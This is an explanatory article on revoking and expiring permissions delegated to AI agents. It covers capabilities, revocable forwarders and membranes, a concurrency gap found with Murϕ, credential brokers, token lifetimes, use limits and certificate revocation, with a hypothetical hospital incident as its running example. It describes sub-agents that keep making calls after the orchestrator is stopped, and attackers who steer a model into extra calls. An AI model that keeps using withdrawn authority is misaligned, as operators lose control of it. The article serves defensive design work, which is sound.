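# Revocation and expiring leases for permissions delegated to AI agents

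## Delegated permissions and why they are hard to take back

In computer security, a permission is a right to do something to a resource, such as read a file, change a firewall rule or spend from an account. People routinely delegate permissions to software, as when someone lets a scheduling app read a calendar. Revocation means ending a permission before it would otherwise end. Operating system designers were already working on revocation in the 1970s. AI agents make it harder because they can pass their permissions to other agents and use them faster than a person can react.

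### Agents, issuers and verifiers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The tools matter most for permissions. The model writes a request, such as to restart a server, and the surrounding software sends it with a credential to the service that controls the server. A credential is any data that proves the agent holds the permission, such as a token, key or certificate. The service checks the credential and then acts or refuses. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of the task, and these need credentials too.

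Every delegated permission has an issuer, a holder and a verifier. The issuer creates the credential and can refuse to create another. The holder, here the agent, presents the credential to the verifier, the service that checks it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on delegating authority to agents, that a verifier should be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions. They separate authentication, which confirms who is asking, from authorization, which determines what the asker may do. Revocation concerns authorization, so an agent can lose a permission while keeping its identity.

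When an agent uses its user's login, the website records only the user's session, and the agent has no separate permission that anyone could revoke. South and colleagues give the example of Operator, OpenAI's browser-driving agent, which kept the user's login as cookies in the browser and so limited the user's ability to revoke its access.

### An emergency at a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an intruder is moving through a hospital group's network at two in the morning. The operator on duty gives a defensive agent, which normally only reads logs, administrative rights over the firewalls, the staff directory and the backup system. The hospital's identity server is the issuer, and it creates a token that states these rights. The three systems the agent can now administer are the verifiers.

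The agent starts twelve sub-agents. Some block network addresses, some lock staff accounts that the intruder may control, and some restore servers from backup. The agent gives each of them part of its own permission, which is called re-delegation. It makes each part narrower than its own permission, which is called attenuation. For example, a sub-agent that blocks addresses gets no rights over backups. By five o'clock the intruder is out. The operator wants the agent to go back to reading logs and the extra rights to be removed everywhere.

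She could delete the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this de-provisioning and recommends it for a compromised agent, because an identity that isn't deleted keeps its registration and trust relationships and remains a dormant threat. But this agent did its job and the hospital needs it tomorrow, so the operator has to remove some permissions and leave the others in place.

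If the person who delegated a permission does nothing, the agent keeps it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for temporary access that remains available after the subtask that justified it has closed. The paper compares two controllers for coding agents. Both made the same grants at the same points, but only one withdrew each grant when its subtask closed. That controller rejected all 10 later attempts to reuse a grant, while the other permitted all 10. This result follows almost directly from the design. The more useful finding is that task success was the same with both controllers in these runs.

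### Lists and capabilities

How hard it is to take a right back depends a good deal on where the record of the right sits. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain the two classic arrangements with a small table of three users and three files:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

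An access control list is one column of this table, and the system stores it with the file. To end Carol's write access to /u/markm/foo, the owner deletes her entry from that file's list. The next time Carol's program tries to write, the system checks the list, finds no entry for her and denies the write. The owner can do this without Carol's cooperation and without knowing where her programs are running.

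A capability is an unforgeable reference or token whose possession is enough to use a resource. A set of capabilities corresponds to a row of the table, and the row sits with the user. When Carol's program presents its capability for the file, the system need not look up her name at all. This makes checking quick and sharing easy, but the owner has now lost the entry she would have deleted. As Miller and colleagues put it, only the subject that holds a capability can remove it, and even the creator of the resource cannot. The owner could destroy the file, but that ends Alice's access as well as Carol's. (Miller and colleagues reject the further conclusion that capability-based access is irrevocable; their remedy needs some preparation before the grant.)

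Lists don't suit every case, because a list has to name its subjects and somebody has to keep the names current. Miller and colleagues observe that list-based systems therefore tend to name coarse, stable subjects such as user accounts. Sub-agents are neither coarse nor stable, and the hospital's twelve might exist for only twenty minutes each. If they all run under one account, the directory's list has a single entry for all of them, and deleting it to stop the sub-agent that went wrong also stops the one restoring the pharmacy server. If they run under the operator's account, deleting the entry locks her out too.

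Tokens avoid the naming problem, which is one reason agent systems rely on them. Many of these tokens are strings that the holder can copy and send to anyone, so they behave like door keys that anyone can duplicate. In a capability-based operating system, by contrast, the system controls the channels along which a reference can travel. Miller and colleagues concede that the pessimistic view of revocation is correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys. A token can still be easier to cancel than a door key, but only if the verifier does more than inspect the token.

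### What cancelling one token leaves open

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can remain after an issuer revokes a token: credentials derived from it, authorizations that services have cached, work they have already accepted, and effects that did not pass through that token. Four difficulties underlie this list, and they deserve separate treatment because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

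News of the revocation may not reach the verifier. Many verifiers check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but a revoked token still has a valid signature, so these verifiers accept it until it expires. Other systems check once and reuse the result. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that evaluate an agent's rights only at start-up, where an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. A verifier can instead fail closed, refusing access when the information needed to decide is missing. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling agents that change infrastructure, fails closed for high-consequence actions whenever the component that executes them cannot get fresh revocation data. During an attack on the hospital, however, the link between a clinic's firewall and the identity server may well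 go down, and a firewall that fails closed would then refuse the defensive agent as well.

A bearer token works for whoever presents it, and the issuer may not know about every copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Suppose the defensive agent wrote its token into a script on a backup server. Stopping the agent's process would leave the script working, and the issuer would have no list of places to look for copies. If the issuer instead notifies every verifier that the token is revoked, the copy stops working too, but this could interrupt a restore that nobody knew depended on it.

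Other permissions may derive from the revoked one. Each of the twelve sub-agents has its own credential, with a separate signature and identifier, so a verifier that rejects the agent's token does not automatically reject theirs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this failure, in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running with nobody governing them. It attributes the failure to a gap in managing agents' identities and lifecycles, and recommends that interrupting a parent also interrupt the agents below it. This is not clearly right in every case, because a sub-agent may also hold an independent permission from someone else, and cutting it off would then stop legitimate work. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, leaves it to the mechanism's designer to specify whether a change higher up should restrict the agents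 below.

Work authorised before a permission is revoked may still run afterwards. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and observes that the local process has exited. All three signals are accurate, but a queue had already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker can still turn that message into a real change. In the hospital, a sub-agent might have scheduled a batch of account lockouts at 4:50 for the seven o'clock shift change. If the directory checks the permission only when it accepts the job, the lockouts happen two hours after the operator withdrew the right to order them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which considers agents that act inside people's online accounts, calls for revocation to stop pending automated execution as well as invalidate credentials.

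### The exposure window

The exposure window, $t_1 - t_0$, is the time between the operator's decision to end a permission, at $t_0$, and the last moment any verifier accepts it, at $t_1$. The slowest verifier therefore determines the length of the window. If a firewall at a remote clinic accepts the token for fifty minutes after the decision, the window is fifty minutes, even if every other firewall refuses it within seconds.

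Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls this the zombie window and defines it as a worst case:

$$W_z = \sup_{A_c,\,t_r}\{\,t - t_r \mid \mathrm{Revoked}(A_p, t_r) \wedge \mathrm{AuthSuccess}(A_c, t)\,\}$$

Here $A_p$ is a parent agent revoked at $t_r$, and $A_c$ is a sub-agent that still passes a verifier's check at the later time $t$. The supremum (sup) is the upper limit of the gap between $t_r$ and $t$ over all sub-agents and revocation times. Deochake measures from the revocation, whereas the definition above measures from the decision to revoke and so also counts the minutes an operator spends finding out which permission to revoke and where.

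A verifier that never consults the issuer will accept a revoked credential until it expires, which can take up to an hour for a one-hour token. That delay may be tolerable when the holder is a person, who can do only so much in an hour. NIST points out that agents can operate at far greater speed and scale than humans, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* makes a similar point about the damage an agent can do by using a human's delegated authority at machine speed.

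Deochake measured this with five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The workers made continuous tool calls using one-hour tokens under OAuth 2.0, the standard protocol web services use to grant access to other software. After Deochake killed the orchestrating agent, the workers made another 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for another 3,555 seconds. At that rate, about four calls a second, they could have made roughly 14,000 calls in the full hour.

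The test was small and supported Deochake's own rival design. He describes killing the orchestrator but doesn't mention cancelling the workers' tokens at the issuer. The 175 calls therefore show what happens when an operator stops only the orchestrator, an easy mistake under pressure, rather than the best that OAuth can do. Still, at four calls a second, the workers would make about 1,200 more calls if the operator needed five minutes to find the right control.

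Effects can continue after the window closes, even if the window is short. The account lockouts scheduled for seven o'clock will still happen even if every verifier refuses every credential by 5:01, because the directory accepted the job earlier and won't check credentials again.

Ending a permission also does not undo what the agent did with it. Zhu and Wang state that irreversible effects from before the cut-off remain historical facts, and they treat rollback as a separate problem. At the hospital, the addresses stay blocked and the accounts stay locked. If a sub-agent copied patient records while looking for the intruder, the copies remain after revocation, which is why *Delegation Rights* proposes that revocation should trigger duties to delete data or limit how long anyone keeps it. Repairs often need the same administrative rights that the operator has just removed. She can make them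 herself in the morning, or she can leave the agent a narrow part of its access until the repairs are finished, which she will then also have to revoke.

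## Revocable forwarders

An owner who may later want to revoke access to a resource can hand out a capability to a forwarder instead of a capability to the resource itself. The forwarder is an intermediary that relays requests to the resource until the owner switches it off. Redell described this method in 1974, and the CAP-III computer system later used it. In 2001 Chander, Dean and Mitchell compared several models of access control and wrote that with capabilities "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues quote this sentence and accept that an owner can't delete a capability that someone else holds, but they reject the conclusion that revocation is infeasible.

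### Redell's construction

Suppose Alice has a capability to Carol and wants to lend Bob the use of it. The names are a convention of this literature and stand for pieces of software, so Carol could be the hospital's staff directory and Bob the defensive agent. Alice first creates two linked objects, a forwarding facet F and a revoking facet R. She sends F to Bob and keeps R. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give a short program for this, which in simplified form is:

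```
make_forwarder(target):
    F: on any message m
           if target is empty, refuse
           otherwise send m to target and return the reply
    R: on "revoke"
           set target to empty
    return F and R

F, R = make_forwarder(Carol)
send F to Bob
```

Bob uses F as if it were Carol. If he sends F a request to lock an account, F forwards it to Carol and returns her reply. When Alice invokes R, R empties `target`, which F also reads. Bob still holds F, but F can no longer forward his messages to Carol.

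Miller and Shapiro explain the disagreement by distinguishing permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can reach directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. Bob never had permission to use Carol, only authority over her through F. Alice ended that authority without changing anyone's permissions. On their reading, Chander and colleagues analysed only permissions, so their model could not capture this kind of revocation.

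The same distinction makes incidents harder to investigate. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a system should give its security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that a list of direct permissions would leave Bob out, because his access depends on how the forwarder behaves.

Bob may also pass his access on to a third program, Ted. He has only ever held F, so F is all he can give. Ted's messages then go through the same F and depend on the same `target`, and when Alice invokes R they stop together with Bob's. Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists or how many other programs have F. This is a large advantage over separately signed tokens, where the hospital's operator would have to deal with the credentials of twelve sub-agents. (Forbidding Bob to share F would add little, since he could relay Ted's requests himself.)

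If Bob and Ted share a forwarder, Alice can't cut off Ted without also cutting off Bob. Bob can make it possible to cut off Ted alone by putting a second forwarder in front of F and giving Ted that one. Alice can still use R to end access for both. Each extra forwarder adds a step to every request that passes through it. Miller and colleagues quote Karger's suggestion that the system cache the result of following such a chain. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS do this. The system has to drop the cached entry when someone invokes R, or access would continue after revocation.

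Forwarders can narrow access as well as end it. In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray gives the example of an architect who shares blueprints with a builder through a file. She puts a read-only forwarder in front of the file and a revocable forwarder in front of that, then gives the builder the revocable one. He can read the blueprints until she disables it, but he can never overwrite them.

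### Replies that contain references

This works only while Bob has no direct reference to Carol. Miller and Shapiro note that their simple forwarder relies on Carol not giving her clients a direct reference to herself.

Services routinely return references. The defensive agent might search the directory for every account that logged in after midnight and receive forty handles, each of which lets the holder lock or unlock one account. A plain forwarder passes the reply on unchanged. Once the operator switches the forwarder off, the agent can no longer search the directory, but it can still use the forty handles, because requests made with them don't go through the forwarder.

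A membrane is a forwarder that also replaces the references in the messages it relays. When the directory returns a handle to an account, the membrane keeps the handle and gives the agent a new forwarder to it. If that account later returns a reference to its owner's mailbox, the membrane wraps that reference too. Murray explains that the wrapping has to work in both directions. If the agent sent the directory an unwrapped reference to itself, the directory could use it to send back references that bypass the membrane. In the revocable version, all the wrappers from one membrane read the same on/off value, so the operator can end access to the directory, the accounts and the mailbox with one switch, but she can't recover data that the agent has already copied.

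A membrane has to recognise a reference in order to wrap it. This is straightforward in an object-capability system, where the language or the operating system keeps references separate from data, but not where a capability is just a string of characters. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell discuss Tahoe-LAFS, a file system whose capabilities are strings. According to its documentation, someone with read-only access to a directory is guaranteed to get only read-only access to its contents. Stefan and Mitchell show that this guarantee can fail because the system cannot distinguish a capability from any other text in a file.

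The tokens and links that AI agents handle are strings too. A storage service may answer a request with a download link that works for anyone who has it, and an intermediary will wrap that link only if its programmer knew to check that reply for one.

### Kernels that track capabilities

An operating system can revoke capabilities without forwarders if its kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices, handles every capability itself. In the seL4 kernel, for example, programs refer to their capabilities by position in tables that the kernel keeps. When a program derives a new capability from one it holds, the kernel creates it and records which capability it came from. The program can later call revoke on the original, and the kernel deletes every capability derived from it, including those that other programs now hold.

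In Alice's case, the kernel would delete both Bob's capability and Ted's. Alice wouldn't need to set up a forwarder before the grant, and requests to Carol wouldn't need an extra step. But the kernel can do this only because every transfer goes through it. If Carol is a web service and Bob sends his token to a server at another company, no kernel has a record of both copies. A forwarder still works there, provided Carol accepts requests only from the forwarder.

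In *CAPSTONE*, Yu, Watt and colleagues propose building a similar power into processors. They start from CHERI, a processor design in which a program can copy a capability like any other pointer, so a program that lends memory can never be sure of getting it back. CAPSTONE adds capabilities that a program can move but not duplicate. The lender can reclaim one even after the borrower has passed it on, and the memory stays unreadable until the lender overwrites it, which protects any secrets the borrower left there. In simulation, the overall slowdown on standard benchmark programs was within 50%. That could be acceptable for isolating programs that share a machine, but CAPSTONE doesn't help with permissions on remote services, which are most of what agents hold.

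### A gap between checking and forwarding

The pseudocode above checks `target` on one line and sends the message on the next. In a program that does one thing at a time, nothing can happen between the two lines. Murray found that this protection disappears when the owner, the switch and the forwarder run at the same time. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed his result in 2011 with Murϕ, a model checker, which works through every state that a small system can reach and reports any state that breaks a stated rule. The rule here was that the forwarder must forward no messages after its owner has switched it off.

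Stefan and Mitchell tested two settings. In the first, which represents a sequential programming language, only one message could be in transit at a time. In the second, which represents operating systems and distributed systems, up to four could be. Their forwarder keeps its on/off value in a separate object, and it queries that object before it relays each message. Murϕ found no violation in the sequential setting. In the concurrent setting it found this one:

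1. Bob sends a request to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder queries the switch and receives the answer "on".
3. Alice turns the switch off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder, relying on the answer from step 2, sends Bob's request to Carol.

The forwarder fails because the answer to a check can stop being true before the forwarder acts on it. Alice's confirmation is also misleading, since Carol receives Bob's request after Alice has been told that the switch is off. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the sequence with three separate processes written in a subset of E, a programming language designed around capabilities. The plain membrane, which has no switch to query, passed in both settings.

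Their repair puts the switch and the sending into one object. The outer forwarder only hands each request to this object, which checks its switch and sends the request on before it handles anything else. The object therefore handles Alice's command either before the check or after it sends the request. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design and found no violation. This is good evidence for the design, although the model was small and programs could not create new objects while it ran.

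The repair doesn't help if Alice's command arrives late. In another sequence that Murϕ found, Alice sends the command first, but the switch processes it only after the forwarder has received the answer "on" for Bob's request. An overloaded network could cause such a delay, and Stefan and Mitchell note that their repaired version has the same weakness. They suggest combining Alice and the switch in a single object, so that no message has to travel between them. That works for two pieces of software on one machine. The hospital's operator has to send her command over a network, so her exposure window lasts at least until the command arrives. (Requests that Carol has already accepted by then are a separate problem.)

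### Brokers for AI agents

The web services that agents use mostly rely on bearer tokens and keys. In 2003, Miller and colleagues discussed SPKI, a system of signed certificates that holders can copy freely. They had not heard of anyone building forwarders for such certificates and doubted whether it was practical. Researchers have since built something close to this for agents, a credential broker that keeps the real credential, receives the agent's requests, and performs the permitted ones itself. In the earlier example, the broker would be F, the web service would be Carol, and the operator's control for switching off the agent would be R.

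*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker for personal accounts such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The broker starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan, and MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user to approve any new ones. It then checks each of the agent's calls against the approved permissions and forwards permitted calls with the user's real credentials. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), reports that MiniScope invalidates session tokens when the user revokes the authorization they depend on. The user can therefore stop the agent without changing her password.

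MiniScope takes its permissions from the OAuth scopes that each service defines, so its guarantees are no finer than those scopes. If a service has a single scope for sending mail, the user can withdraw the agent's right to send mail but can't withdraw only its right to write to one person. For the same reason, MiniScope doesn't directly prevent an attacker from misleading the model into making extra calls within a scope that the user has approved.

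Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, tie each approval to an exact operation. They call the usual practice "authorization by exposure", because letting an agent act means placing a reusable secret within its reach. In their protocol, the agent proposes an operation, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated account. The user reviews it on her own device and signs it. A custodian, their term for the broker, then checks the signature, performs the operation and returns only the result. What the user's device signs is

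$$\beta = H(\text{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o))$$

Here $o$ is the exact description of the operation, and $r$ is a random, single-use value that the custodian issues and that expires within minutes. The label is a fixed text that ties the signature to this step of the protocol, and $\|$ joins the parts together. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that in practice changes whenever the input does. If the agent alters the amount after the user has signed, the custodian computes a different $\beta$ and the signature no longer matches. If someone presents the same approval again, the custodian refuses it because $r$ has already been used.

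An approval for one operation ends with its first use, so there is almost nothing to revoke. But nobody can review four requests a second, the rate at which the workers in Deochake's test made calls. SUDP therefore also lets the user sign a list of operations at once, or approve a standing grant for repeated low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. A standing grant has an expiry time but no limit on uses, so the user needs a way to switch it off at the custodian before it expires, as with any other forwarder.

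Replies are a problem for brokers, as they are for membranes, because a service's response may itself carry further authority. Yu, Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their protocol guarantees only that the custodian's stored secrets don't appear in the response. The protocol is stricter when the operation produces a signature, requiring the user's approval to name the exact message and the intended recipient so that the agent can't use the signature elsewhere.

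### What a broker costs

Switching off a broker stops only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a key in a configuration file, or can use a browser in which the user is logged in, those routes stay open. Developers can't assume that agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools, will close them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the frameworks it audited limit which tools an agent can call, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. Zhou and Zhang add that a lower-level control, such as one that intercepts all of a browser's web requests, can catch actions that a check inside the framework may miss. An operator can close some old routes by replacing the credential at the service and giving the new one only to the broker. SUDP requires regular replacement, along with revocation of the old secret.

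MiniScope and SUDP appear to slow agents only slightly. MiniScope added 1–7% to the time an agent took, and Yu, Geng and colleagues report that SUDP's own steps add less than a millisecond per call. The developers of each system took these measurements, and MiniScope's come from synthetic requests. The demand on users may matter more than the delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

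A broker outage is a bigger worry, because an agent behind a broker has no token of its own and loses access to every service at once. If the hospital's intruder disabled the broker's server, the sub-agents restoring the backups would stop too. A verifier that checks signed tokens, by contrast, can keep working while the issuer is down.

The hospital could run several copies of the broker, but every copy then needs a way to check whether the operator has switched the agent off. If each copy looks this up in a shared database before it makes a call, the answer can go out of date before the call, so the design again has the gap that Murϕ found. If the lookup takes a few milliseconds, only calls already in progress would get through, which most operators could probably accept. If the copies store the answer for ten minutes so that they can keep working during a database failure, an agent that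 has been switched off could continue making calls for up to ten minutes.

In Yu, Geng and colleagues' design, the custodian encrypts its stored credentials with a new key whenever the contents change. They warn that if it discarded the old key material and then crashed before saving the new, nobody could decrypt the credentials again, so the software has to save the new material first.

A broker is also a more valuable target than any one agent, because it can hold the credentials for all of them. SUDP protects the stored credentials with a key that the custodian can recover only with help from the user's authenticator, a device or chip that holds secrets it never releases. Copying the custodian's disk would therefore yield nothing usable. This protection is probably weaker for standing grants, since the custodian needs the user's part of the key for every use and presumably keeps it while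 the grant lasts. The decrypted credential is also briefly in the custodian's memory during each operation. Yu, Geng and colleagues concede that their protocol alone can't protect it there, so they rely on special hardware.

Leaving the credentials with the agents is not obviously safer. Yu, Geng and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them. The operator may not know that an agent has leaked a credential, whereas after a break-in at a broker she at least knows which credentials to replace.

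Investigators depend on the broker as well. A service that receives MiniScope's requests sees the user's real credentials, so its log may not show that an agent made the call. The broker's log may be the only record of which agent was responsible. Karger and Herbert's security officer would have a similar difficulty with forwarders. If an attacker takes over the broker, its log is no longer reliable, and neither is the switch, because the attacker can keep using the credentials after the operator turns the agent off. The operator then has to cancel the credentials with their issuers, and the attacker keeps access until the services stop accepting them.

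## Expiring credentials and early cancellation

Many agents carry their own credentials and present them to each service without a broker. The owner can still limit such an agent by giving it short-lived credentials that must be renewed. To revoke the permission, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The agent can still use its current credential until it expires, unless the issuer has a way to cancel it early.

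### Self-contained tokens

A self-contained token carries all the information a verifier needs to decide on a request. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of text with a signature at the end. In simplified form, the hospital's identity server might issue this one to the defensive agent:

```
issuer:      hospital identity server
subject:     defensive agent
audience:    firewalls, staff directory, backup system
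scope:       administer
issued at:   02:10
expires at:  03:10
token id:    7f3a
signature:   (computed over all the lines above)
```

The issuer computes the signature with a private key that it never shares. Each verifier has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When a firewall receives the token, it checks that the signature matches the text, that the audience includes firewalls, that the scope covers the request, and that the time is before 03:10. If the agent changed the expiry time to 09:10, the signature would no longer match. The firewall can do all of this without contacting the identity server.

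If the operator revokes the token at 02:30, the token still passes the firewall's checks, and the agent keeps its access until 03:10. Ory, whose software issues API keys and tokens, warns in its documentation that JWTs and the related macaroon format are stateless and can't be revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver checks everything offline, and adds that any intermediary slows transactions.

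The issuer's one remedy is to replace its signing key and have every verifier discard the old public key. This invalidates every token signed with the old key, including those held by the hospital's other software. The change also has to reach every verifier, so a clinic cut off from the network would still accept the old tokens.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth commonly uses two credentials. The agent presents an access token to verifiers with every request, and this token often lasts an hour or less. The agent presents a refresh token only to the issuer, to get a new access token. A refresh token may last for months, so the user doesn't have to approve the agent again every hour. Because the issuer can check its own records at each renewal, it can cancel a refresh token without telling any verifier.

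The operator therefore has to cancel the refresh token, because an agent that loses only its access token can immediately request another. If she cancels only the refresh token, the agent can keep working until its access token expires. The OAuth revocation standard recommends that an issuer that cancels a refresh token also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can, but a verifier that works offline will still accept them until they expire.

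Some agents that run without a user have no refresh token. They obtain access tokens with a client secret, which works like a password for software, so the operator has to cancel the secret instead. An ordinary API key has no renewal step, because the agent presents the same key with every call. Such keys have often had no expiry date. Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI added expiry dates for its keys and a maximum lifetime that organisations can enforce.

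The issuer also has to know when to refuse a renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers this harder for agents than for departing employees. Its list of triggers includes a finished task, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls. An identity server sees few of these for itself, so other systems would have to report them. (Some designs also refuse renewal when the agent's parent has stopped running.)

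### The arithmetic of lifetimes

Suppose an access token has lifetime $L$ and the agent replaces it the moment it expires. If the operator cancels the refresh token at a random moment, the access token is equally likely to be at any point in its life. The time remaining, $T$, is therefore uniformly distributed between zero and $L$:

$$E[T] = \frac{L}{2}, \qquad T \le L$$

Software often renews credentials a little early to avoid failed requests. An agent that renews after 80% of the lifetime $L$ always has between $0.2L$ and $L$ left, which averages $0.6L$. An attacker with a stolen refresh token could renew just before cancellation and get the full $L$, so $L$ is the safer figure for planning.

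An agent that makes $r$ calls a second can make up to $rL$ calls after the cancellation. Shorter lifetimes reduce this number but cause more renewals, since $N$ agents need $N/L$ of them a second. The table uses four calls a second, roughly the rate in Deochake's test:

| Token lifetime | Average exposure | Average calls at risk | Maximum calls at risk | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
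| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 7,200 | 14,400 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 600 | 1,200 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 120 | 240 | 17 |

If 1,000 agents use one-minute tokens, the identity server must handle about 17 renewals a second, which should be manageable. Outages are a bigger problem, because one lasting just over a minute stops all 1,000 agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* suggests a lifetime of about five minutes and describes it as workable if transactions finish quickly, although each refresh adds some delay.

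Differences between clocks also limit how short a token's lifetime can usefully be. The JWT standard lets verifiers allow some leeway for these differences, usually no more than a few minutes. A verifier that allows two minutes would accept a one-minute token for up to three minutes.

### Limits on the number of uses

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes expiry by time as "ill-suited for high-velocity agents" and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) works out what this guarantees. The issuer grants a credential for $n$ operations, and the agent must request a new one when it has used them. If the agent has used $k$ of them when the issuer revokes the permission, it can perform at most $n-k$ more, however fast it runs.

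Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation of one agent making 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revoked the permission at the start. The agent then made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a 60-tick lifetime, 2,400 with periodic checks with the issuer, 500 with a notification that was sent immediately but took five ticks to arrive, and 50 with a limit of 50 uses. Nothing in this scenario was random, so all four numbers follow directly from the formulas. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real systems.

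The advantage disappeared in a scenario with ten slower agents, each acting about once every two ticks. A limit of 60 uses allowed 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 29.9 for a 120-tick lifetime and 14.9 for immediate notification. A use limit gives a tighter guarantee than a time limit only when $n$ is smaller than $rL$. An agent that makes two calls a day could keep a 50-use credential for 25 days. An issuer can set both limits, which restricts the agent to at most $\min(n, rL)$ calls.

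Lower use limits require more frequent renewals. With a limit of 50 uses, the agent returns to the issuer for 2% of its operations, and with a limit of 10, it does so for 10%.

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining uses, but a thief with a copy of the token has no reason to keep count. The verifiers would have to count instead. If each of the hospital's firewalls counted separately, a 50-use token would work 50 times at every firewall. If they shared a counter, they would have to consult it for each request and could no longer check tokens independently, as self-contained tokens otherwise allow.

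Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. A single call might delete a database or start exporting one, so a small number of calls could still do a lot of damage.

### Asking the issuer

Under an OAuth standard, a client can cancel a token early by sending it to a revocation endpoint, an address where the issuer accepts such requests. The issuer then marks the token as invalid. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the standard itself allows for some servers getting this information later than others. A more recent proposal, Global Token Revocation, distinguishes a successful request from completed revocation and lets the issuer send a separate notice of completion.

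With introspection, a verifier sends each token it receives to the issuer, which replies whether the token is still active. This can reduce the exposure window to little more than a network round trip, but the issuer must answer a query for every call. If a thousand agents each made four calls a second, the issuer would receive 4,000 queries a second, compared with about 17 renewals a second for one-minute tokens. Verifiers can reduce this load by reusing recent answers, but they will then accept a revoked token until they query the issuer again.

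Even a credential that the service looks up can keep working after it is cancelled. TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable* describes ten trials by the security company Aikido, whose researchers deleted Google API keys while sending three to five requests a second. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, which would fit the deletion reaching some servers before others. Google's interface stated that a deleted key could no longer make requests. According to Aikido, Google regarded the delay as a known property of the system and declined to fix it. Aikido advises users to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch for unexpected use during that time.

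OpenSearch's *Revoke an API Key API* documents a stricter approach for its search and analytics software. When an administrator revokes a key, the system notifies all its nodes that the key is invalid before confirming the revocation. This is easier in one cluster than in a worldwide service. Parakhin warns that if an issuer waits for every participant to acknowledge a revocation, one offline participant can prevent the process from finishing.

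### Certificates

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. Websites have used certificates for decades, and certificate issuers have two main ways to announce revocations.

A certificate revocation list is a signed list of serial numbers that verifiers download from time to time. A verifier using yesterday's list can't detect that a certificate was revoked this morning. The rules for public web certificates also allow issuers up to 24 hours to publish a new list after recording a revocation.

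The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier ask the issuer whether a single certificate has been revoked, much like introspection. Browsers that use it have generally accepted the certificate if no reply arrives, because otherwise an outage at the issuer would make working websites unreachable. The check therefore protects users only when the reply arrives. OCSP requests also reveal to the issuer which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, ended its OCSP service in August 2025 partly for this reason.

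The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers set the rules for public web certificates, has agreed on shorter lifetimes. Since 15 March 2026, a new certificate can last at most 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If a verifier never checks for revocation, a 200-day certificate revoked at a random moment remains usable for another 100 days on average, and a 47-day certificate for about 23. Even the 2029 limit is far too long for an agent with emergency rights. But these rules apply only to certificates for public websites, so the hospital could issue internal certificates that last an hour.

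### Pushed security events

The issuer can also notify verifiers as soon as it revokes a credential. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter, such as an identity server, delivers signed security events to receivers. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, including one for session revocation. Receivers can accept events as they arrive or collect them at intervals. Verifiers can keep checking tokens offline between events, and if an event is lost, the token's expiry still limits the exposure.

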